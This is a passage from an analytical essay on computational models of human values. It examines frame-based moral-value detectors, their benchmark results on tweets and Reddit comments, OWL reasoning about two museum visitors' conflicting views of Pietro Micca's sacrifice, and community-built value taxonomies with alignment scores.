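protest (noun, sense 1)         triggers   Subversion
dictatorship (noun, sense 1)    triggers   Oppression
```

Finally, the detector adds these two facts to the graph. A curator can therefore trace Subversion to the word "protest", whereas a neural classifier would give only the label.

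Longer sentences often receive many labels. De Giorgis tests the detector on "If governments act against democracy we must protest and even fight to defend freedom." It finds six of the theory's twelve categories: Authority ("governments"), Fairness ("democracy"), Subversion ("protest"), Harm ("fight"), Care ("defend") and Liberty ("freedom"). De Giorgis regards this as an advantage over classifiers that give each sentence a single label, because real arguments often involve several values at once. However, one can infer little from the list alone about what matters most to the speaker.

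FRED can't turn every sentence into a graph. *That's All Folks* reports graphs for 944 of 1,000 Reddit entries, and suggests that irregular syntax, very short sentences and slang such as "imho" caused the failures. *EFO* (2024), which applies the same look-up method to emotions, reports graphs for 752 of 786 tweets that express sadness. When FRED does produce a graph, it can still lack an important word, because FRED leaves out some details of subordinate clauses.

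### The speaker's stance

The two triggers in the protest sentence don't show which side the speakers are on. Subversion and Oppression are both violations in Moral Foundations Theory, so the result contains no value. The speakers evidently support the protest and reject the dictatorship. They are probably defending Liberty, but no word in the sentence triggers it. The detector would find the same two violations if someone declared that nobody should organize a protest against dictatorship, because it would look up the same two nouns.

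This is a serious gap for a system that has to handle disagreements, since people on opposite sides of an argument tend to use the same words. Both visitors in the gallery could speak of Micca's sacrifice and his country. ValueNet's core module can represent a speaker's judgement (the appraisal), but the look-up records only that part of a sentence evokes a value.

The graph contains some of the information a program would need to work out the stance. In De Giorgis's example, "Police brutality is a threat to people's trust in institutions," the triggers are "police brutality" for Harm, "trust" for Loyalty and "institutions" for Authority. The graph also shows that the brutality threatens the trust and that the trust is in the institutions. With suitable rules, a program might conclude that the speaker wants to protect that trust.

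De Giorgis gives another example, "The disgusting betrayal will be punished." A look-up finds Betrayal. A human reader also notices that the speaker finds the betrayal disgusting and expects it to be punished, and so infers that the speaker is committed to Loyalty. *Uncovering Values* (Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2022) proposes rules for such cases as future work. For instance, a program could infer a commitment to the opposite value when a violation is negated or is the object of a negative verb such as "condemn".

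*That's All Folks* goes slightly further by including a competency question about the stance towards an entity in a sentence. It answers this question using attitudes that Framester already stores for some verbs. For example, the entry for "steal" marks the person stealing as socially reprehensible. But this is a general attitude to theft, so it would be the same even if the speaker admired the thief.

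### The 2022 test on tweets

Asprino and colleagues tested the detector on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which contains 35,000 tweets on seven topics. Between three and eight trained annotators had labelled each tweet, choosing from five values, five violations and "non-moral". The corpus has no labels for Liberty and Oppression. A label counted as correct if at least half of a tweet's annotators had chosen it. FRED is slow, so the researchers used only 6,075 of the tweets.

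The researchers compared the detector with BART-large, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used it as a zero-shot model, meaning that it assigned labels it was never trained to assign. For each tweet, BART-large estimated how strongly the text implied each label, and the researchers accepted labels that scored at least 90%. In a second version, they added a sentence about the tweet's emotion, such as "This sentence is about joy sentiment." A third version combined the labels from the first two.

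The study measures precision (the share of a method's labels that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the method found). The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high. The table compares the frame-based detector with the third version of the zero-shot model and with random guessing weighted by label frequency.

| Label | Random F1 | Zero-shot F1 | Frame-based F1 |
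|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .11 | .41 | .39 |
| Harm | .17 | .43 | .50 |
| Fairness | .09 | .53 | .13 |
| Cheating | .15 | .38 | .41 |
| Loyalty | .10 | .43 | .34 |
| Betrayal | .07 | .25 | .27 |
| Authority | .05 | .22 | .11 |
| Subversion | .11 | .24 | .21 |
| Purity (Sanctity) | .05 | .12 | .19 |
| Degradation | .06 | .20 | .18 |
| Non-moral | .53 | .62 | .65 |
| All, weighted by frequency | .27 | .45 | .44 |

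The two methods performed almost equally well overall but made different mistakes. The zero-shot model found more of the correct labels (recall of .67 against .48), while a larger share of the frame-based detector's labels were correct (precision of .47 against .38). The detector's result is respectable for a method that needs no training and whose labels can be explained.

However, the near-tie is due in large part to the "non-moral" label, which is by far the most common and on which even random guessing scores .53. Without that label, the unweighted average over the ten values and violations is .27 for the frame-based detector, .32 for the zero-shot model and .10 for random guessing. Detecting whether a tweet is moral is also less useful for reasoning about disagreements than identifying which value it is about.

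A large supply of triggers doesn't seem to guarantee good results. Authority has the most word senses in the thesis's count, yet the detector found only 8% of the tweets that annotators had labelled with it, and 85% of its own Authority labels were wrong. Betrayal has the fewest word senses but did better on both measures. (The module may have changed between the test in 2022 and the thesis in 2023, so the comparison is rough.)

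Asprino and colleagues discuss in detail one false label, given to a tweet that condemns anti-Islam bigotry after the Paris attacks and points out that ISIS murders more Muslims than anyone else. The annotators chose Cheating and Harm. The detector found both but added Purity, because DBpedia's entry for "Muslim" triggers that value. The researchers explain that purity includes the spiritual side of life. But here "Muslims" refers to the victims of a crime, and the writer doesn't appeal to purity. A museum guide that worked this way would attribute a concern for purity to anyone who mentioned Muslims.

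Some of the apparent errors may still come from the comparison rather than the detector. De Giorgis objects that the documentation of such corpora does not make clear whether annotators should mark every value in a text, only those that a word expresses directly, or only the most prominent one. His detector lists everything it finds, so if annotators marked only the most prominent value, some of its extra labels would be correct but counted as wrong. This could explain low precision, but not why the detector missed so many of the labels that the annotators did choose.

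BART-large is also much smaller than the language models people use for this task today, so the result shows only how the frame-based detector compared with a model from the same period.

### Folk values in Reddit comments

De Giorgis and Gangemi suspected that the theories were part of the problem. People care about being punctual, fit or well off, but neither Schwartz's theory nor Moral Foundations Theory has categories for these. They therefore collected more than 350 candidates, mainly from seven web pages that list "core", "personal" or "cultural" values. They merged duplicates such as Winning and Victory, arranged the rest in a taxonomy and linked them to the two theories where possible. The resulting ontology module, FOLK, has more than 300 values according to the paper, but "more than 200" according to De Giorgis's thesis. A second module, That's All Folks, contains the triggers.

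De Giorgis and Gangemi tested the modules on the first 1,000 entries of the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, and FRED produced graphs for 944 of them. Each entry is one annotator's labelling of one sentence, so the 944 entries contain only 306 different sentences. Annotators chose at least one moral foundation in 228 entries, "non-moral" in 563, and "thin morality" in 153. De Giorgis and Gangemi interpret "thin morality" as a moral tone that none of the foundations captures.

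The detector found at least one folk value in 855 of the 944 entries, including 635 of the 716 that annotators had called non-moral or only thinly moral. De Giorgis and Gangemi conclude that folk values reveal moral content that the annotators' categories missed.

This is plausible for some of the thinly moral entries, where the annotators thought something was missing. But there are too few of them to explain the result. Even if all 153 were among the 635, the detector would still have found folk values in 482 of the 563 entries that the annotators considered non-moral.

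The alternative explanation is that the detector over-triggers. With more than 300 values and triggers from so many resources, almost any sentence contains a matching word. The figures fit this well, since the detector found a folk value in 89% of the non-moral and thinly moral entries and, by subtraction, in 96% of those with a moral foundation. A detector that responds to nearly every sentence can hardly separate the two groups. The groups are also more alike because the same sentence can appear in both when annotators disagreed. De Giorgis concedes in his thesis that more detections are not an improvement in themselves, though he considers them necessary for understanding the whole meaning of a sentence.

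The paper's own example also suggests over-triggering. A commenter writes that Emmanuel Macron may be flawed, but that it is far more dishonest to steal and expose his data in the hope of changing "the course of a national election". The commenter adds that this is much more dangerous than voting for one flawed man. Two annotators chose "thin morality" and one "non-moral". The detector found Loyalty and Betrayal from Moral Foundations Theory and three folk values:

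| Folk value | What triggered it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | "course" | FRED chose the wrong sense, presumably a course of study. |
| Rigor | "act of dishonesty", through the frame Law | FRED seems to have taken "act" for a piece of legislation. |
| Risk | "dangerous", directly and through the frame RiskySituation | The commenter warns of a danger, while the web lists mean a willingness to take risks. |

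De Giorgis and Gangemi acknowledge only the first of these as an error, calling it a bit of noise. But the commenter doesn't seem to appeal to any of the three folk values. Loyalty and Betrayal fit better. "Expose" evokes a frame for revealing secrets, which triggers Betrayal, while "national" and "dishonest" both lead to Loyalty. De Giorgis and Gangemi point out that the two labels look contradictory in a plain list, but the graph shows that they come from different parts of the comment.

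One example doesn't show how common such errors are. To find out, people would have to check whether the triggers in a sample of sentences express the values assigned to them, and the paper reports no such check.

In his thesis, De Giorgis used the same entries to measure how often the detector agreed with each of five annotators on the moral foundations. The detector agreed with them in 38% to 43% of cases, and a zero-shot model in 10% to 22%. But always choosing the most common label, usually "non-moral", would have agreed with them in 61% to 79% of cases. Among the entries with a moral foundation, that strategy would have agreed in only 25% to 48% of cases, and the detector does better than it for three of the five annotators.

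De Giorgis emphasises that the detector's accuracy is the same with or without the non-moral and thinly moral entries. The figures are identical to two decimal places for all five annotators. This is a strange coincidence, since those entries make up three-quarters of the data, and De Giorgis does not explain it.

### Roles instead of single words

The look-up method treats each trigger separately, although a frame describes how the participants in a situation relate to each other. The 2024 experiment by Lazzari and colleagues, described earlier, used more of this structure by matching roles instead of looking up words, but the intended value ranked first in only 30% of the sentences.

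Because the value descriptions share such general roles, this method finds values in almost any text, as the folk-value detector does. Lazzari and colleagues accept this as part of the design, and their online demonstration has no "non-moral" result. They also warn that a match means only that someone could interpret the sentence in terms of that value, not that the sentence belongs in that category.

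The reasoner's output was more useful when combined with other information. LightGBM, a classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 45% accuracy with word counts alone (weighted so that words found in few sentences count more) and 62% with the reasoner's output added. When the researchers replaced the word counts with sBERT, a neural network that represents whole sentences as lists of numbers, adding the reasoner's output raised LightGBM's accuracy from 42% to 57%.

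No person had labelled the sentences, so the researchers used another program to measure their emotional tone as a partial check. The sentences for Fairness and Loyalty were positive on average, and those for Oppression and Cheating scored lower. This makes it less likely that the language model had ignored the examples, but a positive tone does not show that a sentence is about fairness.

Another classifier, a logistic regression, gives each word and each value description a weight that people can inspect. Authority was the only value whose own description was among its ten most heavily weighted features. For Care, the descriptions of Subversion and Harm were among the top three. The name "John" also had a lot of weight for several values, including Degradation and Cheating. Lazzari and colleagues recognise this as a by-product of how they generated the sentences, because the language model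 happened to use the name more often in stories about some values than in others. Part of the accuracy may therefore come from patterns in this language model's writing, which would not help classify the remarks of real visitors.

Accuracy also conflicts with explainability, which was the main reason for using an ontology. LightGBM typically relies on tens of thousands of decision trees, too many for anyone to follow. A single decision tree is easy to read, but it reached only 42% accuracy with the same word counts and reasoner output.

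## What a reasoner can conclude about two users' positions

In his thesis, De Giorgis claims that the modules for the two theories let a program infer whether two people share a value or hold conflicting values. The gallery scenario tests this claim, and De Giorgis and colleagues use it to answer every competency question for both theories. Most of their answers follow from the axioms. But the answers describe the visitors' values rather than their disagreement, and some depend on how a person classified a word beforehand.

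### Patriotism and self-preservation, line by line

De Giorgis and colleagues link the word "patriotism" to both societal security and caring (devotion to the people one is close to), and link "self-preservation" to self-direction of action. A reasoner can derive the rest from the axioms. In the listing, "opposing" is short for the property *OpposingValueMotivation*.

```
UserA
 1  Patriotism is a SocietalSecurity situation         word link
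 2  Patriotism is a Caring situation                   word link
 3  Patriotism is a Conservation situation             from 1
 4  Patriotism is a SelfTranscendence situation        from 2
 5  attitude: some SelfProtection, only SelfProtection from 3
 6  focus:    some Personal or some Social             from 3
 7  attitude: some Growth, only Growth                 from 4
 8  focus:    some Social, only Social                 from 4
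 9  opposing: some Openness, only Openness             from 3
10  opposing: some SelfEnhancement,
              only SelfEnhancement                     from 4

UserB
11  SelfPreservation is a SelfDirectionAction situation  word link
12  SelfPreservation is an Openness situation          from 11
13  attitude: some Growth, only Growth                 from 12
14  focus:    some Personal, only Personal             from 12
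15  opposing: some Conservation, only Conservation     from 12
```

These lines match the published results. Patriotism has a social focus, both attitudes, and opposing motivations in two groups. Self-preservation has a growth attitude and a personal focus, which is the opposite of UserA's.

The reasoner cannot conclude that the two values are opposed, though they seem to be, since patriotism belongs to Conservation (line 3) and self-preservation to Openness to Change (line 12). Line 9 guarantees only that patriotism has at least one opposing motivation in Openness to Change, which may not be UserB's self-preservation. Similarly, a chess player who has an opponent from the Turin club is not necessarily playing every member. A developer could easily write a query that compares the groups and reports an opposition, but the reasoner would not have derived it.

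If an editor entered the missing link by hand, the reasoner would conclude that UserB's concern for staying alive is a form of self-enhancement, like the pursuit of power or success, because line 10 places everything that opposes patriotism in Self-Enhancement. Lines 9 and 10 together imply that anything opposed to patriotism belongs to two groups. On Schwartz's circle, only hedonism belongs to both, and neither user has mentioned pleasure.

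### One value with two attitudes

Line 5 guarantees that patriotism has at least one self-protective attitude. Line 7 implies that every attitude of patriotism is a growth attitude, including that one. So patriotism has at least one attitude, and every attitude it has is both self-protective and growth-oriented. The published result suggests instead that patriotism has two separate attitudes.

This causes no trouble as long as the two classes of attitude can overlap. But since one attitude is proactive and the other reactive, an editor might reasonably declare the classes disjoint, so that nothing can belong to both. UserA's patriotism, which belongs to both, would then make the ontology inconsistent, and the reasoner could no longer give useful answers about anything in it.

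Neither the 2022 paper nor the thesis prints such an axiom, so a developer should check the OWL file for one before entering UserA's patriotism. Declaring the four groups disjoint would cause the same problem because patriotism belongs to two of them.

One solution is to remove "only" from the attitude axioms. Patriotism could then have two separate attitudes, but the reasoner could no longer infer that a wish for novelty has no self-protective attitude. Another solution is to split UserA's patriotism into concern for the safety of the state and devotion to fellow Italians.

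The split would also show that whether the two users' values are opposed depends on what UserA means. Concern for the state belongs to Conservation, which is opposed to UserB's group. Devotion to fellow Italians belongs to Self-Transcendence, which is opposed to Self-Enhancement and so not to UserB's value. It is unclear from the scenario which of the two UserA means.

### Groups that define each other

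The opposition axioms define the groups in pairs. A Conservation situation is one that has opposing motivations, all of them in Openness to Change, and Openness to Change situations are defined the same way in terms of Conservation. OWL allows such circular definitions, but they leave a lot undetermined.

Suppose that two situations, *a* and *b*, oppose each other, and that an editor has stated that they oppose nothing else. Four classifications satisfy both definitions:

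| | *a* belongs to | *b* belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conservation | Openness to Change |
| 2 | Openness to Change | Conservation |
| 3 | Both | Both |
| 4 | Neither | Neither |

The definitions of Self-Enhancement and Self-Transcendence have the same form, so *a* and *b* could just as well belong to those. It is like defining "left" and "right" only as opposites of each other. Someone who learned only this would know that the two differ, but not which hand is which.

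The axioms on attitude and focus rule out some possibilities. For example, if the attitudes are disjoint, nothing can belong to both Conservation and Openness to Change, which rules out row 3. But these axioms work in only one direction, so a person still has to place each situation in a group, by hand or through word links.

The property *opposedTo* in the moral foundations module is symmetric, but De Giorgis and colleagues do not describe *OpposingValueMotivation* as symmetric. Without symmetry, the reasoner can infer that patriotism has an opposing motivation in Openness to Change, and that this motivation is opposed by one in Conservation, but it cannot infer that the Conservation motivation is patriotism.

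The oppositions can't be used to check the classification, because the reasoner derives them from it. If a word link puts a value in the wrong group, the reasoner derives the wrong opposition as readily as it would the right one.

### Self-preservation as personal security

UserB's self-preservation may be such a case. It seems to fit better under personal security than under self-direction of action. Schwartz and colleagues define self-direction of action as the freedom to determine one's own actions, and personal security as safety in one's immediate environment. One of their questionnaire items for personal security is about secure surroundings and avoiding danger. UserB objects to Micca's death, not to any restriction of his freedom. If anything, Micca was exercising self-direction when he sent his comrade away and lit the fuse.

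Moving self-preservation there changes most of the results:

| | Under self-direction of action | Under personal security |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Openness to Change | Conservation |
| Attitude | Growth | Self-protection |
| Focus | Personal | Personal, social or both |
| Opposing group | Conservation | Openness to Change |
| Does it belong to a group opposed to one of patriotism's groups? | Yes | No |

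The reasoner can no longer infer a group opposition, because both visitors now hold a Conservation value. Patriotism also belongs to Self-Transcendence, but that group's opposite is Self-Enhancement, which does not include personal security. If the reasoner has only the axiom for Conservation, which does not specify a focus, it cannot infer an opposition in focus either. It can infer one if the ontology also includes the theory's placement of personal security on the personal side of the circle.

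The visitors disagree about Micca as much as before, but a program that looked for opposed groups of values would now report that their values are compatible. This is not a flaw in Schwartz's theory, which describes how motives generally relate, because two values from the same group can still conflict in a particular case like Micca's.

It would help if a program could choose the right category from what people write. However, De Giorgis collected triggers only for Schwartz's ten values of 1992, which do not separate personal from societal security. In his thesis, he tries to recover some of the narrower values by searching the graphs of Reddit comments for combinations of triggers and roles:

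| Value | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Societal security | A trigger for security that acts on an institution or organisation | No match. After he replaced security with care, benevolence or support, he found a comment about helping the stability of the European Union. |
| Personal security | A trigger for security that acts on people | A comment about defending "people's actions" in a courtroom |
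| Self-direction of action | A trigger for self-direction combined with opinions, reasoning or public expression | No match. He found one after replacing self-direction with liberty, benevolence or support. |

De Giorgis counts the courtroom comment as a success, but defending what someone did has little to do with their safety. He attributes the lack of matches for societal security to the small number of triggers for security. More triggers might help, but these searches are not a reliable way to decide between self-direction and personal security for UserB.

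### Liberty and Care in the moral foundations module

In the version of the scenario for Moral Foundations Theory, UserA values the liberty of Italy and UserB values Micca's life. The results are:

```
1  LibertyOfItaly        is an instance of  Liberty
2  PietroMiccaSacrifice  is an instance of  Harm
3  CareOfPietroMicca     is an instance of  Care
4  CareOfPietroMicca     opposedTo          PietroMiccaSacrifice
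5  PietroMiccaSacrifice  opposedTo          CareOfPietroMicca
```

Line 5 follows from line 4 because *opposedTo* is symmetric. Both lines relate UserB's value to Micca's deed but not to UserA's value, because Liberty is opposed to Oppression, which nobody in the gallery defends.

A curator can therefore see that a country's freedom and a man's life are at stake, and connect the two herself because she knows that the explosion that served that freedom also killed the man. The reasoner would need this as a fact, along with an axiom that relates values through the acts that serve or harm them. De Giorgis and colleagues include no such axiom in the module.

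Changing the label on UserA's value would not help. The current label, Liberty, is debatable, because Kadastik and colleagues describe patriotism and self-sacrifice for the group as virtues based on Loyalty. But if an editor classified the value as Loyalty, its opposite would be Betrayal instead of Oppression, and still not Care.

In Moral Foundations Theory, values are opposed only to violations, so two people who each defend a value will never have opposed categories. A program could produce an opposition by inferring that UserA supports Harm, because UserA approves of the deed and the deed is an instance of Harm. But this would misrepresent UserA, who is proud of Micca's courage and doesn't want anyone to get hurt.

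### Mentioning a value and holding it

To avoid this mistake, a program can use the core module's distinction between recognising a value and holding it. With the module's three types of situation, the gallery scenario could look like this (the column headings are informal, and the values come from the version for Schwartz's theory):

| Type | Who | About what | Value | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
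| Commitment | Micca | His own act | Patriotism | |
| Recognition | UserA | Micca's commitment | Patriotism | |
| Recognition | UserB | Micca's commitment | Patriotism | |
| Appraisal | UserA | Micca's act | Patriotism | Desirable |
| Appraisal | UserB | Micca's act | Self-preservation | Undesirable |

A search for people who recognise patriotism in the painting finds both visitors, but a search for people committed to patriotism finds only Micca. The scenario describes UserA as sharing this value, so an editor should add a commitment for UserA too. The reasoner will not infer that commitment from UserA's appraisal, because De Giorgis and his colleagues give no axiom that would allow it. Such an axiom would be unwise, since people can apply standards they do not share, as a dog show judge may when she marks down a poodle under rules she disagrees with.

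UserB has no recorded commitment to patriotism, but under the open-world assumption a reasoner cannot conclude from this that UserB lacks one. This is right, since someone can love their country and still think that Micca should have run.

The table also contains the disagreement, in which two people appraise the same act in light of different values and reach opposite judgements. A query for this pattern would find the disagreement whether an editor had classified self-preservation as self-direction or personal security, and it would work equally well with Liberty and Care. However, it would not show that the visitors rank the values differently. UserB might judge the act undesirable partly because they believe the garrison could have blocked the tunnel in another way.

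Filling in such a table from what people write is harder. The trigger look-up finds values that a text evokes, which at best supports a recognition. In his thesis, De Giorgis examines how much more a program can learn from the roles in the graph. One Reddit user wrote that "your boss steals much more from you than taxes ever have". The word "steals" triggers Cheating, and the boss, who does the stealing, triggers Authority. A program can conclude that the comment presents someone in authority as a cheat. De Giorgis regards this as evidence of a latent conflict, but not as enough to derive the writer's stance.

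A reasoner can also misinterpret negation. The writer of a second comment says that "we" won't elect Marine Le Pen because she is "a fascist lite". The word "elect" triggers Authority, and the graph marks this situation as false. A program that treated this as support for the opposite category would conclude that the writer favours Subversion. De Giorgis warns against this inference in both theories, because denying one value does not commit a person to its opposite.

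He proposes a narrower rule for Moral Foundations Theory. If someone actively blocks a violation, such as Harm, a program may treat this as a commitment to the matching value, at least on that occasion. But the program should not infer a commitment to a violation when someone blocks the matching value. The rule gives sensible results in the gallery if we count an objection as blocking. UserB objects to the harm done to Micca and so counts as committed to Care, while UserA's approval of the deed implies no commitment to Harm.

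The rule can still fail because people have other reasons to prevent harm. A company that repairs a leaking tank may only want to avoid a fine.

### Conflicts that hold for every action

The visitors' appraisals conflict over an act, which suggests defining conflicts between values in terms of acts too. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) defines them this way in a simple formal model. Each value has a number, called its value state, that rises when an action promotes the value and falls when an action goes against it. An action's effect can depend on the circumstances.

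Two values conflict if an action, in given circumstances, promotes one and demotes the other. They conform if the action promotes both or demotes both. In an example from the paper, a buyer cares about frugality and quality. Buying a flimsy plastic table for $100 instead of a sturdy wooden one for $200 promotes frugality but demotes quality. If the shop then halves the price of the wooden table, buying it promotes both.

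The same applies to Micca's fuse. Lighting a very short fuse promotes patriotism at the expense of self-preservation, while lighting one long enough to let him escape promotes both. If Count Solaro was right, Micca thought his fuse was long enough.

Chhogyal and colleagues also define a stronger relation. Two values *v* and *w* are inherently conflicting if one of the following holds for every action, in all circumstances in which someone can perform it:

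- *v* rises and *w* falls
- *v* falls and *w* rises
- neither changes

Two values count as inherent opposites only if each changes in at least one case, so a pair can't qualify merely because no action affects it. Examples are a free market and a regulated economy, and the pro-choice and pro-life positions on abortion. Such a conflict doesn't depend on the action, so a program can detect it by checking whether one person holds a value whose inherent opposite the other person holds.

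By this definition, the visitors' values do not conflict, because at least one action, lighting a long fuse, promotes both patriotism and self-preservation. The definition seems right to separate the two cases, because the visitors disagree about what Micca should have done in a particular tunnel but could easily agree about a soldier who saved the citadel and got out alive.

Inherent conflict also differs from opposition on Schwartz's circle. Opposed values tend to conflict, but some acts serve both. For example, a minister who uses her position to protect a forest may serve power and universalism at once.

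Inherent conflict and opposition on Schwartz's circle also have different structures. Chhogyal and colleagues prove that if two values inherently conflict with a third, they must always rise and fall together. They then treat the two as the same value, so each value has at most one inherent opposite. On Schwartz's circle, self-direction and stimulation are both opposed to conformity. If opposition meant inherent conflict, self-direction and stimulation would be one value, and most of the circle's distinctions would disappear.

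Chhogyal and colleagues have in mind pairs of values in which each side is held by some people. They reject "unhealthy lifestyle" as the opposite of "healthy lifestyle" because it would be an artificial value that nobody holds. The same could be said of Harm or Betrayal, although the pairs in Moral Foundations Theory look more similar to theirs in that each value has exactly one violation. Care and Harm also do not always move in opposite directions. The explosion protected the garrison and killed Micca, so it served Care for some people and did Harm to another.

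In practice, no one can check every action in all circumstances, so an ontologist would have to decide which pairs of values conflict inherently. Even the paper's own examples are open to question. Free contraception can reduce abortions without restricting anyone's choice, so both sides of the abortion debate might see it as promoting their value. The weaker definition, which refers to a particular action, is more useful for disagreements like the one in the gallery.

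OWL can represent part of the conflict between patriotism and self-preservation. An editor could enter that lighting the fuse promotes patriotism and goes against self-preservation, and add an axiom that two values conflict if the same act promotes one and goes against the other. The reasoner would then infer that the two values conflict, which neither module states. But the inferred link would connect only the values and leave out the act. Adding the case of the long fuse later would not remove the link, because new facts never cancel an earlier conclusion in OWL. To include the act, the editor could instead define a class of acts that promote patriotism at the expense of self-preservation, but this would require a separate class for every pair of values.

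### Strength, rankings and exceptions

A full account of the disagreement would also include how strongly each visitor holds a value, which value each one ranks higher and when they would make an exception, all of which are difficult to express in standard OWL.

An editor can record a number for how strongly a user holds each value, such as 6 out of 10 for UserB's patriotism and 9 for self-preservation. The reasoner can compare each number with a fixed threshold, for example to classify everyone above 8 as strongly committed. But standard OWL has no axiom for comparing one stored number with another, so the reasoner cannot conclude that self-preservation matters more to UserB than patriotism. An ordinary program that reads the numbers from the ontology could easily make that comparison.

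Another problem with rankings is that an OWL relation connects exactly two things, so a relation between two values can't also include the person who ranks them. If an editor used one relation for both visitors' rankings, the ontology would contain both "patriotism is more important than self-preservation" and the reverse, without recording which visitor holds which view.

The editor could create a separate ranking relation for each user. A proper ranking is transitive (if UserB ranks life above country and country above fame, UserB ranks life above fame) and asymmetric (if UserB ranks life above country, UserB does not also rank country above life). The usual form of OWL does not allow an editor to declare a relation both transitive and asymmetric, because it restricts declarations to guarantee that a reasoner always finishes. The editor would have to give up either the inference about fame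 or the check for circular rankings. Other formalisms represent rankings directly.

OWL axioms hold without exception. Suppose an ontology has the axiom that whoever puts self-preservation first disapproves of all self-sacrifice. If UserB puts self-preservation first but approves of a mother who dies saving her child, the editor has to rewrite the axiom or accept a contradiction. Adding "except for one's own child" resolves this case, but the next exception will require another change.

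Kadastik and colleagues use a logic that handles this better in DEGARI 2.0, their reasoning tool for museums. It allows statements about typical members of a class, each with a probability between 0.5 and 1. An invented example is:

```
0.8 :: T(Patriot) ⊑ AdmirerOfMicca
```

The statement that typical patriots admire Micca has a probability of 0.8. A patriot who does not admire him is untypical and does not contradict the statement. With several such statements, the logic assigns a probability to each combination of statements holding or failing. If a second statement has a probability of 0.7, the probability that both hold is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The probability is 0.24 that only the first holds, 0.14 that only the second holds and 0.06 that neither does.

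The calculation assumes that the statements are independent, which is doubtful for closely related attitudes. The probability describes how likely a patriot is to admire Micca, not how strongly a patriot admires him.

DEGARI 2.0 applies this logic to museum objects rather than to visitors' positions, and its results still depend on the words in the objects' descriptions. A preliminary test used Wikipedia descriptions of twelve items from the Hecht Museum in Haifa. The tool classified the Bar Kochva rebellion, a Jewish revolt against Roman rule, under Sanctity and awe because its description contained the words "surprise", "torture" and "kill".

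## The case for value taxonomies made by the people concerned

Much in the gallery scenario depended on whether UserB's self-preservation was classed as self-direction or personal security. De Giorgis and colleagues made that choice for UserB, but a museum could have asked UserB directly. Some researchers would go further and let the people who use a system supply the categories themselves. They argue that a word like "fairness" has little definite meaning until people apply it in a particular setting, so a list drawn up elsewhere will often miss what those people mean by it.

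### Why the setting matters

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, argue from their work with several communities that the people concerned should make their own value taxonomies. One of their cases is uHelp, an app Osman helped develop for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. Fairness came up as an important value in discussions with potential users. A group of single parents in Barcelona took it to mean balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who constantly ask for help and never offer any. A community that supports older people rejected this meaning because it wanted its older members to feel free to ask for help without volunteering. Fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

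Moral Foundations Theory splits Fairness into Equality and Proportionality, which captures part of this difference. Evenly divided work is a kind of equality, and give and take is a kind of proportionality. But a program that evaluates a rule for the app also needs a specification of what should be equal, and among whom.

Bednar and Winkler make a similar point about security in *Ontologies and Knowledge Bases*. An engineer who knows only that security means freedom from harm can't tell whether users want her to encrypt their data or install video surveillance. Ben, who worried about the leaky database behind the park cameras, might want encryption but object to surveillance.

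A fixed list can also omit values that matter in a particular place. Doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona started from the four principles of their profession (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice), but cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life also came up in discussion. Osman and d'Inverno also report that firefighters in Costa Rica hold categorically different values from those in Catalonia.

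All of this is compatible with Schwartz's theory. He expects groups to differ in their priorities, and he could place pain control under benevolence. Osman and d'Inverno accept the evidence that people share some basic values, but they disagree with Schwartz's claim that values transcend specific situations, because they think a value's meaning changes with context and over time.

### From fairness to something a program can measure

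Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI*, turn this view into a data structure, the value taxonomy. It has a set of nodes *N*, a set of links *E* from more general nodes to more specific ones, and a function *I* that gives nodes their importance. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness". Others are properties that a program can check, and these can stand only at the bottom. The taxonomy for uHelp looks like this:

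```
fairness
  reciprocity
    balanced give and take
      p1: requests for help in proportion to offers
      p2: requests in proportion to times chosen to help
  fair treatment
    balanced division of labour
      p3: tasks spread evenly over the volunteers
    fitting reward
      (no property yet)
```

The two properties under "give and take" give different results for a member who keeps offering help but never gets chosen. Under *p2*, the app would stop her from asking for anything. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community noticing this and adding *p1*.

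Importance runs from −1 (strong opposition) through 0 (indifference) to 1. A parent's importance is the average of its children's, so it can't exceed that of its most important child. People rarely rate every node, so a program fills in the rest from the ratings it has. Each community can set its own importances, and a zero removes a property from consideration in that setting.

The program can then calculate how well a rule or a pattern of behaviour fits a taxonomy. It multiplies the importance *I* of each property by the degree *s*, from 0 to 1, to which the behaviour satisfies it, and averages the results over the *n* properties:

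```
alignment = ( I(p1)·s(p1) + ... + I(pn)·s(pn) ) / n
```

In the paper's example, a community satisfies one property, of importance 1, to degree 0.5 and another, of importance 0.5, to degree 0.9. Its alignment with fairness is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

Now suppose that Anna and Ben join a help app with eight neighbours, and both give fairness an importance of 0.9. Anna means give and take, which she measures by the share of members who ask for help no more often than they offer it. Ben means an even workload. He measures it by the share of tasks that could stay where they are if the volunteers had to split the work equally. The group does twenty tasks a month and is considering two rules:

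- **Offer rule:** Nobody may ask more often than they offer. All ten members offer help, but two of them end up doing six tasks each and the other eight do one each. An equal split would be two each, so eight of the twenty tasks would have to move.
- **Rota:** Anyone may ask, and four volunteers take turns, with five tasks each. The other six members ask without offering.

| | Give and take | Even workload | Anna's score | Ben's score |
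|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer rule | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Rota | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 |

If a program stored only the label and importance of each value, it would have the same entry for both users, "fairness, 0.9", and their disagreement over the rota would look like a dispute about facts. With the taxonomies, the program can trace the disagreement to two meanings of "fairness". It can also look for a compromise. A third rule that satisfied Anna's property to degree 0.8 and Ben's to degree 0.9 would score 0.72 with her and 0.81 with him.

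But the numbers need careful handling. In the 2023 paper, the community for older people gives reciprocity an importance of −0.5, because its members actively don't want it, while in the later versions the importance is 0. If Ben also gave reciprocity −0.5, the offer rule would score only (−0.5 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.02 with him. The averaging rule would also reduce the importance of fairness itself to 0.2, even though Ben cares about fairness as much as before.

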